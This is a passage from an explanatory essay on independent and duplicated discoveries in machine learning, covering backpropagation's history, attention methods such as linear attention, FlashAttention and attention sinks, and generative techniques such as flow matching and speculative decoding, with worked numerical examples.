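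Much of the repetition happened because the research communities were separate. Researchers used the same calculation to study flight paths, rounding errors, chemical plants and neural networks, and those working on one of these problems had little reason to read about the others. Rediscoveries continued in other fields even after the method became famous in one. Griewank, a numerical analyst, rediscovered the reverse mode in the summer of 1987, the year after the *Nature* paper, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. Within neural network research, one widely read paper seems to have been enough to end the rediscoveries.

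But separation can't explain what happened to Werbos. He took his method in person to Ho in control theory and to Marvin Minsky, who had written the best-known book on the limits of simple neural networks, and neither took it up. In 1975 he lent his thesis to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, who later admitted it had got buried in paperwork. Its title, *Beyond Regression*, didn't mention neural networks, and Kanal wondered whether a different title would have helped.

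Slow computers are a weaker explanation for the delay in discovery. Schmidhuber says that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and Minsky suggested in a 1991 interview that the machines of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive, since backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions. But the first problem on which Hinton seriously tried the method needed only 8 inputs, 3 hidden units and 8 outputs, or about 60 weights. Each repetition takes roughly 300 arithmetic operations on a network that size, so 100,000 repetitions take about 30 million. The IBM 7094 in Copenhagen, where Helsinki researchers took their heavy computing jobs, could do roughly 100,000 operations a second and would have finished in minutes.

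A toy problem like that might not have persuaded many people in 1970. More impressive demonstrations did need better machines. Terrence Sejnowski's NETtalk, for example, was a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text. Computing power helps to explain when backpropagation became popular, and why researchers didn't accept it for networks with many layers until about 2010. It doesn't explain why Rumelhart's group put the method aside for two years in the early 1980s, when computers could already run the experiments that later changed their minds.

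Low interest in neural networks better explains the 1970s. *Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran-Rodriguez, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Werbos was looking for support between those dates. Schmidhuber objects that neural network research continued throughout, especially outside the English-speaking world, so the lack of interest was partly local.

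Interest in neural networks wasn't enough to produce backpropagation, though. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff worked on them in the early 1960s, when the subject was fashionable, and Widrow later said they had badly wanted something like backpropagation. Their units imitated the spikes of real neurons by outputting 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. This output is flat except at the threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the two-weight network above used such a unit, $\partial L/\partial a$ and the derivative for $w_1$ would both be zero, and the backward pass would give no information about how to change the first layer.

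This assumption about neurons probably did as much damage as any other cause. Werbos had seen the problem and proposed units whose output varied continuously. By his account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-0 spike generator, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. More than a decade later, Hinton asked the ten students in his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. They all refused, partly on the grounds that neurons can't send real numbers to each other, so he spent a weekend writing it himself.

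## Which attention methods did more than one group devise?

The transformer as a whole has no obvious duplicate, but in several cases more than one group devised the same improvement to its attention layers. The time between these discoveries ranges from a few days to 29 years.

### How attention works

For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's activations by three tables of weights to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The queries and keys determine which tokens the layer takes information from, and the values are the information itself. In a language model, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the output for token $i$ is

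$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function turns the scores $s$ into the proportions $p$.

Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers ($d = 1$), and the third token in a text has the query 2.

| Token | Key | Value | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Proportion |
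|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |

The output is $0.245 \times 10 + 0.090 \times 20 + 0.665 \times 30 = 24.2$.

Attention computes a score between each token and every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A model generating text also has to store the keys and values of all the tokens so far. The methods below are all meant to reduce either the computation or the memory, or to let a model handle longer texts.

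### Linear attention and fast weights

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, made the cost grow in proportion to the length of the text. They replaced the exponential $e^{q \cdot k}$ with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. The query then factors out of both sums:

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} v_j \, (\phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q_i))}{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q_i)} = \frac{S_i \, \phi(q_i)}{z_i \cdot \phi(q_i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j \, \phi(k_j)^\top, \quad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)$$

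The model only needs to keep the table $S$ and the list $z$. It adds each new token's contribution to them and can then discard that token's key and value. The $\phi$ that Katharopoulos and colleagues used adds 1 to any positive number, so in the example the keys become 1.5, 1 and 2, and the query becomes 3. That gives $S = 15 + 20 + 60 = 95$ and $z = 4.5$, and the output is $(95 \times 3)/(4.5 \times 3) = 21.1$. Softmax attention gave 24.2 because it is a different function from linear attention. They reported generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

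Schmidhuber had described a similar system in 1991. A "slow" network reads an input $x_i$ at each step and produces two lists, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Their outer product, a table of every entry of $a_i$ times every entry of $b_i$, changes the weights of a second, "fast" network, which computes the output:

$$W_i = \sigma(W_{i-1} + a_i b_i^\top), \qquad y_i = W_i x_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how the two systems are related. If one removes the softmax from ordinary attention and uses the raw scores as the proportions (leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$), then

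$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j (k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i = W_i q_i, \qquad W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$$

This is the 1991 system with $v$ replacing $a$, $k$ replacing $b$, a separate query replacing $x$, and no $\sigma$. Linear attention adds the function $\phi$ and the division by $z_i \cdot \phi(q_i)$. Schmidhuber is arguing for his own priority, but the algebra is short enough for anyone to check.

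The equivalence doesn't extend to ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that writing the exponential exactly as a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ requires infinitely long lists, so no finite table of fast weights can reproduce softmax attention.

The update rule in linear attention is probably a rediscovery of the one in the fast weight systems of the 1990s. The likeness was public before 2020, since according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Ba and colleagues had shown in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to those systems. But Katharopoulos and colleagues do not discuss fast weights in their review of related work, and they reached the rule by a different route, starting from the transformer and looking for a similarity function that needed less computation. Using the rule as a faster substitute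 for softmax attention is not a rediscovery, since there was no transformer to speed up in 1991.

The update rule arguably wasn't new in 1991 either. Schlag and colleagues list memories built from outer products going back to 1961, including Hopfield networks. They say the 1991 network differed because it learned what to store, whereas the earlier systems stored given patterns by fixed rules. That distinction is fair, but if it makes the 1991 system a separate contribution, the additions of 2020 should be judged the same way.

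Linear attention also has a much closer duplicate in work by Shen and colleagues, who used linearised attention to detect objects in images. Katharopoulos and colleagues describe that work as concurrent with their 2020 paper. But Schlag and colleagues cite a 2018 version of it, which would make the 2020 paper a rediscovery of Shen's work too.

The connection with fast weights also led to a new update rule. A table with $d$ columns can hold at most $d$ associations without interference, because the keys have to be at right angles to each other. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the purely additive update with one that first looks up the value stored under a key and then corrects it, much like Widrow and Hoff's 1960 learning rule. They report that Peng and colleagues concurrently proposed an update with the same aim that uses a gate instead.

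### Exact attention with less memory

One can compute softmax attention exactly by reading the keys and values one at a time. The usual method instead stores the whole table of scores, which has $n^2$ entries for a text of $n$ tokens. For years many researchers assumed that this was unavoidable and looked for approximations.

Computers can't represent very large exponentials. In common number formats, $e^s$ overflows once the score $s$ reaches about 89. The standard fix is to subtract the largest score from every score before exponentiating, which leaves the proportions unchanged. But a program that processes the scores one at a time can't identify the largest until it has processed them all.

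The solution is to subtract the largest score so far and correct the running totals whenever a larger one turns up. Let $m$ be the largest score so far, $r$ the sum of the exponentials and $u$ the sum of the values weighted by them:

$$r = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}, \qquad u = \sum_j v_j \, e^{s_j - m}$$

When a new score $s$ arrives with value $v$, the new maximum is $m' = \max(m, s)$. Multiplying an old term $e^{s_j - m}$ by $e^{m - m'}$ gives $e^{s_j - m'}$, so a single multiplication corrects each total however many tokens it covers:

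$$r \leftarrow r \, e^{m - m'} + e^{s - m'}, \qquad u \leftarrow u \, e^{m - m'} + v \, e^{s - m'}, \qquad m \leftarrow m'$$

At the end the output is $u / r$. In the three-token example, the totals develop as follows.

| After token | $m$ | $r$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.503 | 36.39 |

The result is $36.39 / 1.503 = 24.2$, as before.

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) published the rule for $m$ and $r$ in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*. They worked at the chipmaker Nvidia and wanted to speed up the softmax a model uses to choose its next word, not the one inside attention. A 1962 method for computing a variance in one pass inspired their version, which accessed memory three times per number instead of four and ran up to 1.3 times faster.

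In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021), Rabe and Staats gave the full rule for attention, including $u$. For a text of 16,384 tokens, their program at Google needed 17 megabytes of extra memory, compared with a gigabyte for the standard one. After posting their first draft, they learned that Hanhwi Jang and colleagues had already published the idea of postponing the division to the end, as "lazy softmax", in 2019. They acknowledged this in a revised version, which still doesn't cite Milakov and Gimelshein, who had used the same running maximum. So both halves of the rule were probably rediscoveries, the first after about two and a half years and the second after about three and a half. Neither earlier group had pointed out that the rule removes the need for a large table of scores in attention.

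Five months later, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, published a much faster program based on the same mathematics. A graphics processor (GPU) has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds at least 40 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. Each of the chip's 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of fast memory, and together these transfer about 19 terabytes a second. Standard attention spends most of its time moving the table of scores to and from the main memory. FlashAttention loads blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, updates the running totals there, and never writes the table to the main memory.

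In one test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, because the program recomputes the scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. But it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better on memory traffic for every size of fast memory.

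The two groups describe the relationship between their methods differently. Rabe and Staats call FlashAttention "a CUDA implementation of memory-efficient attention" (CUDA is Nvidia's programming system for its chips), suggesting it is their own algorithm on other hardware. They attribute their own lack of a speedup partly to Google's TPU chips, on which standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory traffic well. Dao and colleagues credit Rabe and Staats and call the blockwise softmax well established, but list several differences. They set out to reduce memory traffic rather than total memory. They update a single output as they go, whereas Rabe and Staats store a partial result for every block and combine them at the end. They also worked out a simpler backward pass. Rabe and Staats's program was roughly a third slower than standard attention when it had to compute gradients.

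The running softmax in FlashAttention is best treated as a follow-up, since Rabe and Staats had published it months earlier and Dao and colleagues cite them. FlashAttention's analysis of memory traffic and its fast GPU program have no known duplicate. Milakov and Gimelshein already had the goal of reducing memory traffic in 2018, however. Their paper ended by suggesting that softmax be merged with the preceding layer to avoid a trip to main memory, which they expected to be harder.

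### Longer contexts in 2023

In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers and hobbyists could run and modify themselves. Meta had trained the models on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and they failed on longer texts.

LLaMA encodes word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. These scores can become very large at distances that never occurred in training.

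Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that one can squeeze the positions of a long text into the familiar range. If $f(x, m)$ is the rotated form of a query or key $x$ at position $m$, $L$ is the original limit and $L'$ the new one, they use

$$f'(x, m) = f\!\left(x, \frac{mL}{L'}\right)$$

To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, for example, one divides every position by four, so position 6,000 becomes position 1,500. Neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a step apart. This spacing did not occur in training either, but the attention scores vary smoothly between whole-number distances. Chen and colleagues at Meta proved a bound on the interpolated scores about 600 times tighter than the corresponding bound outside the trained range.

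On books, the smallest LLaMA model had a perplexity above 1,000 at 8,192 tokens, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 1,000 equally likely next tokens. Interpolation and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced this to 6.95. Fine-tuning on long texts without interpolation gave 7.69 even after 10,000 steps.

A hobbyist known as kaiokendev published the same change in a blog post the same month, extending the limit from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. Chen and colleagues say they heard of the post just before they released their paper, and call it concurrent work. The two almost certainly had the idea independently. Chen's team at Meta had fine-tuned models with up to 65 billion weights, on as many as 128 GPUs, and could hardly have done so between hearing of the post and releasing the paper. Kaiokendev's post came out before the paper did. Both built on RoPE and LLaMA.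 The mathematics is identical, and EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, credits both in its account of the method. Another contributor soon posted a follow-up that changed three lines of code and extended the limit without any fine-tuning.

In the second duplicated result of 2023, two groups found a way for models to handle texts of unlimited length, such as a day-long conversation, without further training. Both stored the keys and values of the first few tokens along with those of the most recent tokens. Storing only the most recent ones also saves memory, but models break down as soon as the first few tokens drop out, even if those are thousands of tokens back and contain nothing important.

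Two groups devised methods that let a language model handle long text by keeping the first few tokens along with the most recent ones. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) appeared first, in August. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) followed in September with a method called StreamingLLM. In one of the second paper's tests, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first 4 and the last 1,020.

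Both groups also had to stop the distance between the first tokens and the current one from growing indefinitely. Han and colleagues cap it at the longest distance seen in training. Xiao and colleagues number the stored tokens consecutively, skipping the discarded ones. If both methods keep the same amount of recent text, the distances differ by only a few positions, so the methods are almost identical in practice. Han and colleagues' method can also bring back a few high-scoring tokens from the middle of the text, which helps on tasks that depend on earlier information.

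Their explanations differ more than their methods. Xiao and colleagues argue that softmax forces the attention proportions to add up to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. It goes to the first tokens, which they call "attention sinks", because every later token can see them. Han and colleagues argue that the first tokens carry hidden information about position and have activations unlike any others, so removing them leaves the network in a state unlike those it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.60 after replacing the first four tokens with line breaks, which shows that the content of these tokens hardly matters and is consistent with both explanations.

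Xiao and colleagues call the other work concurrent and acknowledge that the method resembles theirs, but claim the discovery of attention sinks as their own. Their account of why the groups were independent is less secure than the one for position interpolation, because both first authors did at least part of the work as interns at Meta. Both had Meta researchers as co-authors, including Yuandong Tian, who also co-wrote the position interpolation paper. There is no evidence that the idea passed between the groups, but it could easily have done so in conversation, and a month is long enough to copy a change this small.

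Xiao and colleagues trained small models from scratch with an extra token at the start of every text to serve as an attention sink, and found that these models needed to keep only that one sink. They report that Darcet and colleagues had, in parallel, found image transformers concentrating attention on unimportant background patches, and had also added extra tokens, called registers. The mechanism is the same, though Darcet's group thought the patches were storing information about the whole image. Xiao and colleagues also cite Evan Miller's earlier proposal to add 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that attention weights need not add up to one. This worked less well in their tests than a learned sink token.

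### Trainable sparse attention in 2025

In February 2025, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released very similar attention designs within days of each other. Earlier methods such as Quest (2024) selected which stored keys and values to read for each query, which reduced the computing resources needed to run models that had already been trained. The new designs also used selection during training, so that the model could adapt to reading only part of the text.

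Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention, or MoBA, divides the text into consecutive blocks. As *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it averages the keys in each block and scores the block by the product of the current query with that average:

$$e_{t,u} = q_t \cdot \bar{k}_u$$

where $t$ is the current token and $u$ the block. It then applies ordinary softmax attention to the highest-scoring blocks and the current one. With blocks of 500 tokens and eight selected blocks, for example, a token 50,000 tokens into a text would read at most 4,500 tokens.

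The method in DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) also scores blocks and reads the best ones in full, but it adds two other branches, one that reads compressed summaries of all the blocks and one that reads the most recent tokens. The model draws information from the summaries and also uses their scores to select blocks. DeepSeek designed the method around the way GPUs move data, and reported that a model pretrained with it matched or beat one with full attention and ran much faster on texts of 64,000 tokens.

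The two designs use the same mechanism but different mathematics. A competent reader of DeepSeek's paper could build MoBA without any new idea. It is less clear that a reader of the MoBA paper could build DeepSeek's design, because MoBA uses its averages only to select blocks and never attends to them. The timing is good evidence of independence, since neither company could have pretrained and tested a model with a new kind of attention in the few days between the publications. Both companies may have drawn on Quest and similar methods.

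Later that year, Native Sparse Attention appeared at ACL and MoBA at NeurIPS. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote that the lack of an efficient GPU program had held back MoBA's adoption. They wrote one, and found that using smaller blocks and slightly blending neighbouring keys made block selection more accurate. Two of them had also worked on StreamingLLM.

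DeepSeek has since moved to other designs. Its next one, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, uses a small, low-precision scoring network to select what to attend to (*SparseBalance*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4 combines a scoring network of this kind with compressed keys and values, according to *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026). *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the original design, Native Sparse Attention, did worse than full attention when models were trained from scratch on texts of 128,000 tokens, with a final loss of 1.117 compared with 1.085. The researchers who made this comparison were promoting a rival method, which matched full attention, so the result deserves some caution.

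Companies and universities produced many more sparse designs in 2026, and *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) cites about half a dozen, including one from the Chinese company MiniMax. Some are meant to achieve similar savings. For example, IndexCache reuses one layer's selection of tokens in other layers, while HySparse shares stored keys and values. Despite this common aim, none of these designs is yet a well-documented duplicate of another.

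### What the short lags have in common

For both position interpolation and the trick of keeping the first few tokens, independent versions appeared within about a month of each other. In both cases, everyone who used the open models ran into the same limit on length. Anyone could download a model and test a fix that took only a few lines of code, so a hobbyist could compete with a team at Meta.

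Native Sparse Attention and MoBA appeared even closer together, but only the first of these conditions applied. Both companies needed attention that used less compute on long texts, and each had to train its own models to find out whether a design worked. Public models and small code changes let more people find a result, but a few well-equipped laboratories with the same problem can also find it independently.

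Groups working on the same problem don't always find the same solution quickly, though. By 2020 many groups were trying to reduce the memory that attention needs, and the running softmax takes only a few lines of code. Nvidia's researchers had published its central step in 2018, but in late 2021 Rabe and Staats found that people commonly believed exact attention needed memory proportional to the square of the text's length. Most of the effort had gone into approximations.

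## Why did several generative modelling and sampling methods appear in twos and threes?

A generative model produces new examples, such as pictures or text, that resemble its training data, usually by turning random numbers into outputs. Four methods for training or running such models each came from two or three groups within months of each other. The core of each method is a few lines of mathematics, so readers can compare the versions line by line.

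### The reparameterisation trick

Suppose a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss $f(z)$ depends on a number $z$ drawn from the normal distribution with those parameters. Training requires the derivatives of the average loss with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Backpropagation can't compute them because it has to differentiate each step between the parameters and the loss, and it can't differentiate a random draw.

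An older method, the score function estimator, needs only the value of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(z) \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma^2} \right]$$

This is correct on average, but estimates from single draws vary so much that training is slow. The reparameterisation trick draws the noise first and then computes $z$ from it:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu} = f'(z), \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \sigma} = f'(z) \, \epsilon$$

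$z$ has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the chain rule applies. For example, with $f(z) = z^2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the average loss is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so the true derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are 2 and 1. A draw of $\epsilon = 0.4$ gives $z = 1.2$ and estimates of 2.4 and 0.96. Across many draws, the estimates for $\mu$ have a variance of 1, compared with about 22 for the score function estimator.

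Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, used the trick to train the same kind of model, now called a variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, reads an example $x$ and outputs a mean and standard deviation for each number in a short list $z$. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct $x$ from a random draw of $z$. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

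$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ for differing from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. After training, the decoder can turn samples from $p(z)$ into new examples.

Rezende and colleagues write the draw as $\mu + R\epsilon$, where the table $R$ lets the entries of $z$ vary together, and they stack several layers of random numbers. With one layer and a diagonal $R$, their model is mathematically the same as Kingma and Welling's. Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla also published the trick, in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Bayes for non-Conjugate Inference* (2014), but applied it to statistical problems such as choosing variables for a logistic regression. Maddison and colleagues credit all three groups with independently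 introducing the trick into variational inference, the branch of statistics that the bound comes from.

The first two preprints appeared about a month apart. Rezende and colleagues could have copied a one-line trick in that time, but they could hardly have added the theory and the experiments on several image collections that they reported. They write that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously", and Kingma and Welling added a matching acknowledgement in a revision.

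Both groups were trying to improve on the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which also trains an encoder and a decoder but uses two losses that don't combine into a single objective. Parts of the trick were already known. Rezende and colleagues cite theorems from 1958 and 1964 about gradients of Gaussian averages, and a 2011 paper by Alex Graves that used them to train neural networks. Kingma and Welling cite a similar reparameterisation from 2013. The concurrent discovery was therefore mainly the combination of the trick with an encoder network. The versions have merged into one method, which is now known by the names Kingma and Welling gave it.

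### Gumbel-softmax and Concrete

The trick works only if $z$ changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so it fails when $z$ is a choice between categories. The choice jumps from one category to another, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as with the all-or-nothing units of early neural networks.

A known method called the Gumbel-max trick at least separates out the noise. For each category $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it draws $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks the category with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$. This selects each category with exactly the right probability, but picking the largest is still a jump. In November 2016 Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues both replaced that step with a softmax:

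$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result is to a definite choice. Here is one draw for three categories:

| Category | $\pi_i$ | $g_i$ | $\log \pi_i + g_i$ | $y_i$ at $\tau = 1$ | $y_i$ at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.493 | 0.388 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.204 | 0.518 | 0.947 |
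| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.909 | 0.094 | 0.000 |

The Gumbel-max trick would pick category 2. At a low temperature, the smooth version puts almost all its weight on that category, but its gradients vary more from draw to draw.

Both papers also derive the probability density of $y$, and their formulas are identical once Maddison's $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are renamed $\pi$ and $\tau$. The groups differ in how they use it to train a variational autoencoder. Maddison and colleagues put the new density into the loss, which keeps the lower bound valid for the smoothed model. Jang and colleagues keep the formula for definite choices and acknowledge that the result is no longer a true bound. They also offer a "straight-through" version, which makes a definite choice in the forward pass and uses the smooth one only for the gradient.

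Jang and colleagues call the other group's discovery independent, and Maddison and colleagues call Jang's concurrent. The two discoveries have a strong common source, since both groups were extending the reparameterisation trick and both cite a 2014 paper, co-written by Maddison, for the Gumbel-max trick. Jang worked at Google Brain and Maddison at DeepMind, both under the same parent company, so the idea could have passed between them informally, but there is no evidence that it did.

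The two names merged quickly. *Stochastic Sequential Neural Networks with Structured Inference* (2017) already uses "Gumbel-Softmax" for the method and "Concrete" for the distribution. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) cites two papers for the same technique. Gumbel-Softmax is now the usual name, although the software library TensorFlow uses a third, RelaxedOneHotCategorical.

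### Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants

Another way to generate an image is to start from random pixels and change them gradually until they form a picture. A network $v(x, t)$ gives the velocity, meaning how fast and in what direction to change the pixel values $x$ at time $t$, with noise at $t = 0$ and a finished image at $t = 1$. These models, called continuous normalizing flows, date from 2018. Training them took a lot of compute because every training step had to simulate the whole path between noise and image.

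In autumn 2022 three groups found the same way to avoid the simulation. One draws a noise sample $x_0$ and a training image $x_1$, picks a random time $t$, and trains the network to predict the velocity of a point travelling straight from one to the other. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, called this rectified flow and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

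Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, let each path end in a small cloud of width $\sigma_{\min}$ around the training image. For straight paths their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(x_t, t) - \big(x_1 - (1 - \sigma_{\min})\,x_0\big) \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = \big(1 - (1 - \sigma_{\min})t\big)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Setting $\sigma_{\min} = 0$ gives the loss of Liu and colleagues.

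Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, allow any smooth path $I_t$ that starts at $x_0$ and ends at $x_1$. Their loss looks different:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \|v(I_t, t)\|^2 - 2\, \partial_t I_t \cdot v(I_t, t) \right] = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(I_t, t) - \partial_t I_t \big\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|\partial_t I_t\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't affect training. On a straight path, $\partial_t I_t = x_1 - x_0$, and the rest is again the loss of Liu and colleagues.

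This works even though many lines pass through the same point in different directions and the network can't distinguish them. Training with squared error makes it predict their average velocity. If two equally likely lines cross at a point with velocities 3 and 1, for example, the best prediction is 2. All three groups proved that following the average still turns the noise into samples distributed like the training images, because at each place and moment the average carries the same total amount of probability in and out as the individual lines do.

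The frameworks around this loss differ:

- Lipman and colleagues start from Gaussian noise and include the curved paths of diffusion models, the leading image generators of the time, as special cases. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, their straight paths scored 14.45 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better) and took 138 network evaluations per image. Diffusion paths with the same training method scored 16.88 and took 187.
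- Liu and colleagues can start from any distribution, for instance turning human faces into cat faces. They also added "reflow", which trains a second model on the start and end points that the first one produces. The new lines cross less, so the paths become nearly straight and a single large step can produce a good image.
- Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden can also connect any two distributions, and show how to optimise the path itself. They mostly used a curved path, $\cos(\tfrac{1}{2}\pi t)\,x_0 + \sin(\tfrac{1}{2}\pi t)\,x_1$.

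Liu and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2022, as did Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, and Lipman and colleagues posted theirs in October. Lipman and colleagues call the other two concurrent, while Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden call the others "co-incident works". Citations like these cause citation-based counts to miss such twins. Copying is unlikely, since Lipman and colleagues' largest model alone took 500,000 training steps, each on about 1,500 images.

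The groups drew on the same recent work. Lipman and colleagues cite the same two earlier attempts to avoid simulation as Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden do. Both groups say that one attempt scaled badly and that the other, which several of Lipman's team had co-written, had biased gradients. Diffusion models provided a template because their training already replaced an unknown average target with a known target for each example. Lipman and colleagues also note that their first theorem follows from a 2021 result by Stefano Peluchetti.

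The duplicates have largely merged under the name flow matching. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits all three papers and lists uses in images, video, speech, proteins and robotics. The straight-line version is still used, for example to generate human movement in *Unified Number-Free Text-to-Motion Generation Via Flow Matching* (2026). The name "rectified flow" is still used for some image generators, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden's framework has been a separate line of research since *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) extended it to unify flows and diffusions.

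### Speculative decoding

A language model normally needs one full pass through the network for every token it generates. Most of the time in each pass is spent fetching weights from memory, so checking five tokens in a single pass takes little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities at all those positions in one pass.

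The program must use the drafts without changing the probability distribution of the large model's output. Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the small model's. The program keeps a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$ and discards the rest of the draft. If it keeps every drafted token, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities, which the same pass has already computed. With four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model therefore yields between one and five tokens.

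| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Drafted and kept | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The small model drafts A too often, so the program keeps A only five times in seven. It rejects 20% of all drafts and replaces them equally often with B and C, which the small model drafts too rarely. The total probabilities of A, B and C then match $p$ exactly.

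This holds in general. The chance of drafting $x$ and keeping it is $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. The chance of a rejection is $1 - \sum_y \min(p(y), q(y))$, which equals $\sum_y \max(0, p(y) - q(y))$ because $p$ sums to one. That sum is also what one divides by to turn the replacement weights into probabilities, so it cancels:

$$\Pr(x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x)$$

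*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) made the language model T5-XXL two to three times faster in this way. About two months later, in February 2023, Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind published the same rule as "speculative sampling" and reported a similar gain on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They describe the two projects as concurrent and independent, with the same core idea. In the published version of their paper, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias also call DeepMind's work an independent implementation.

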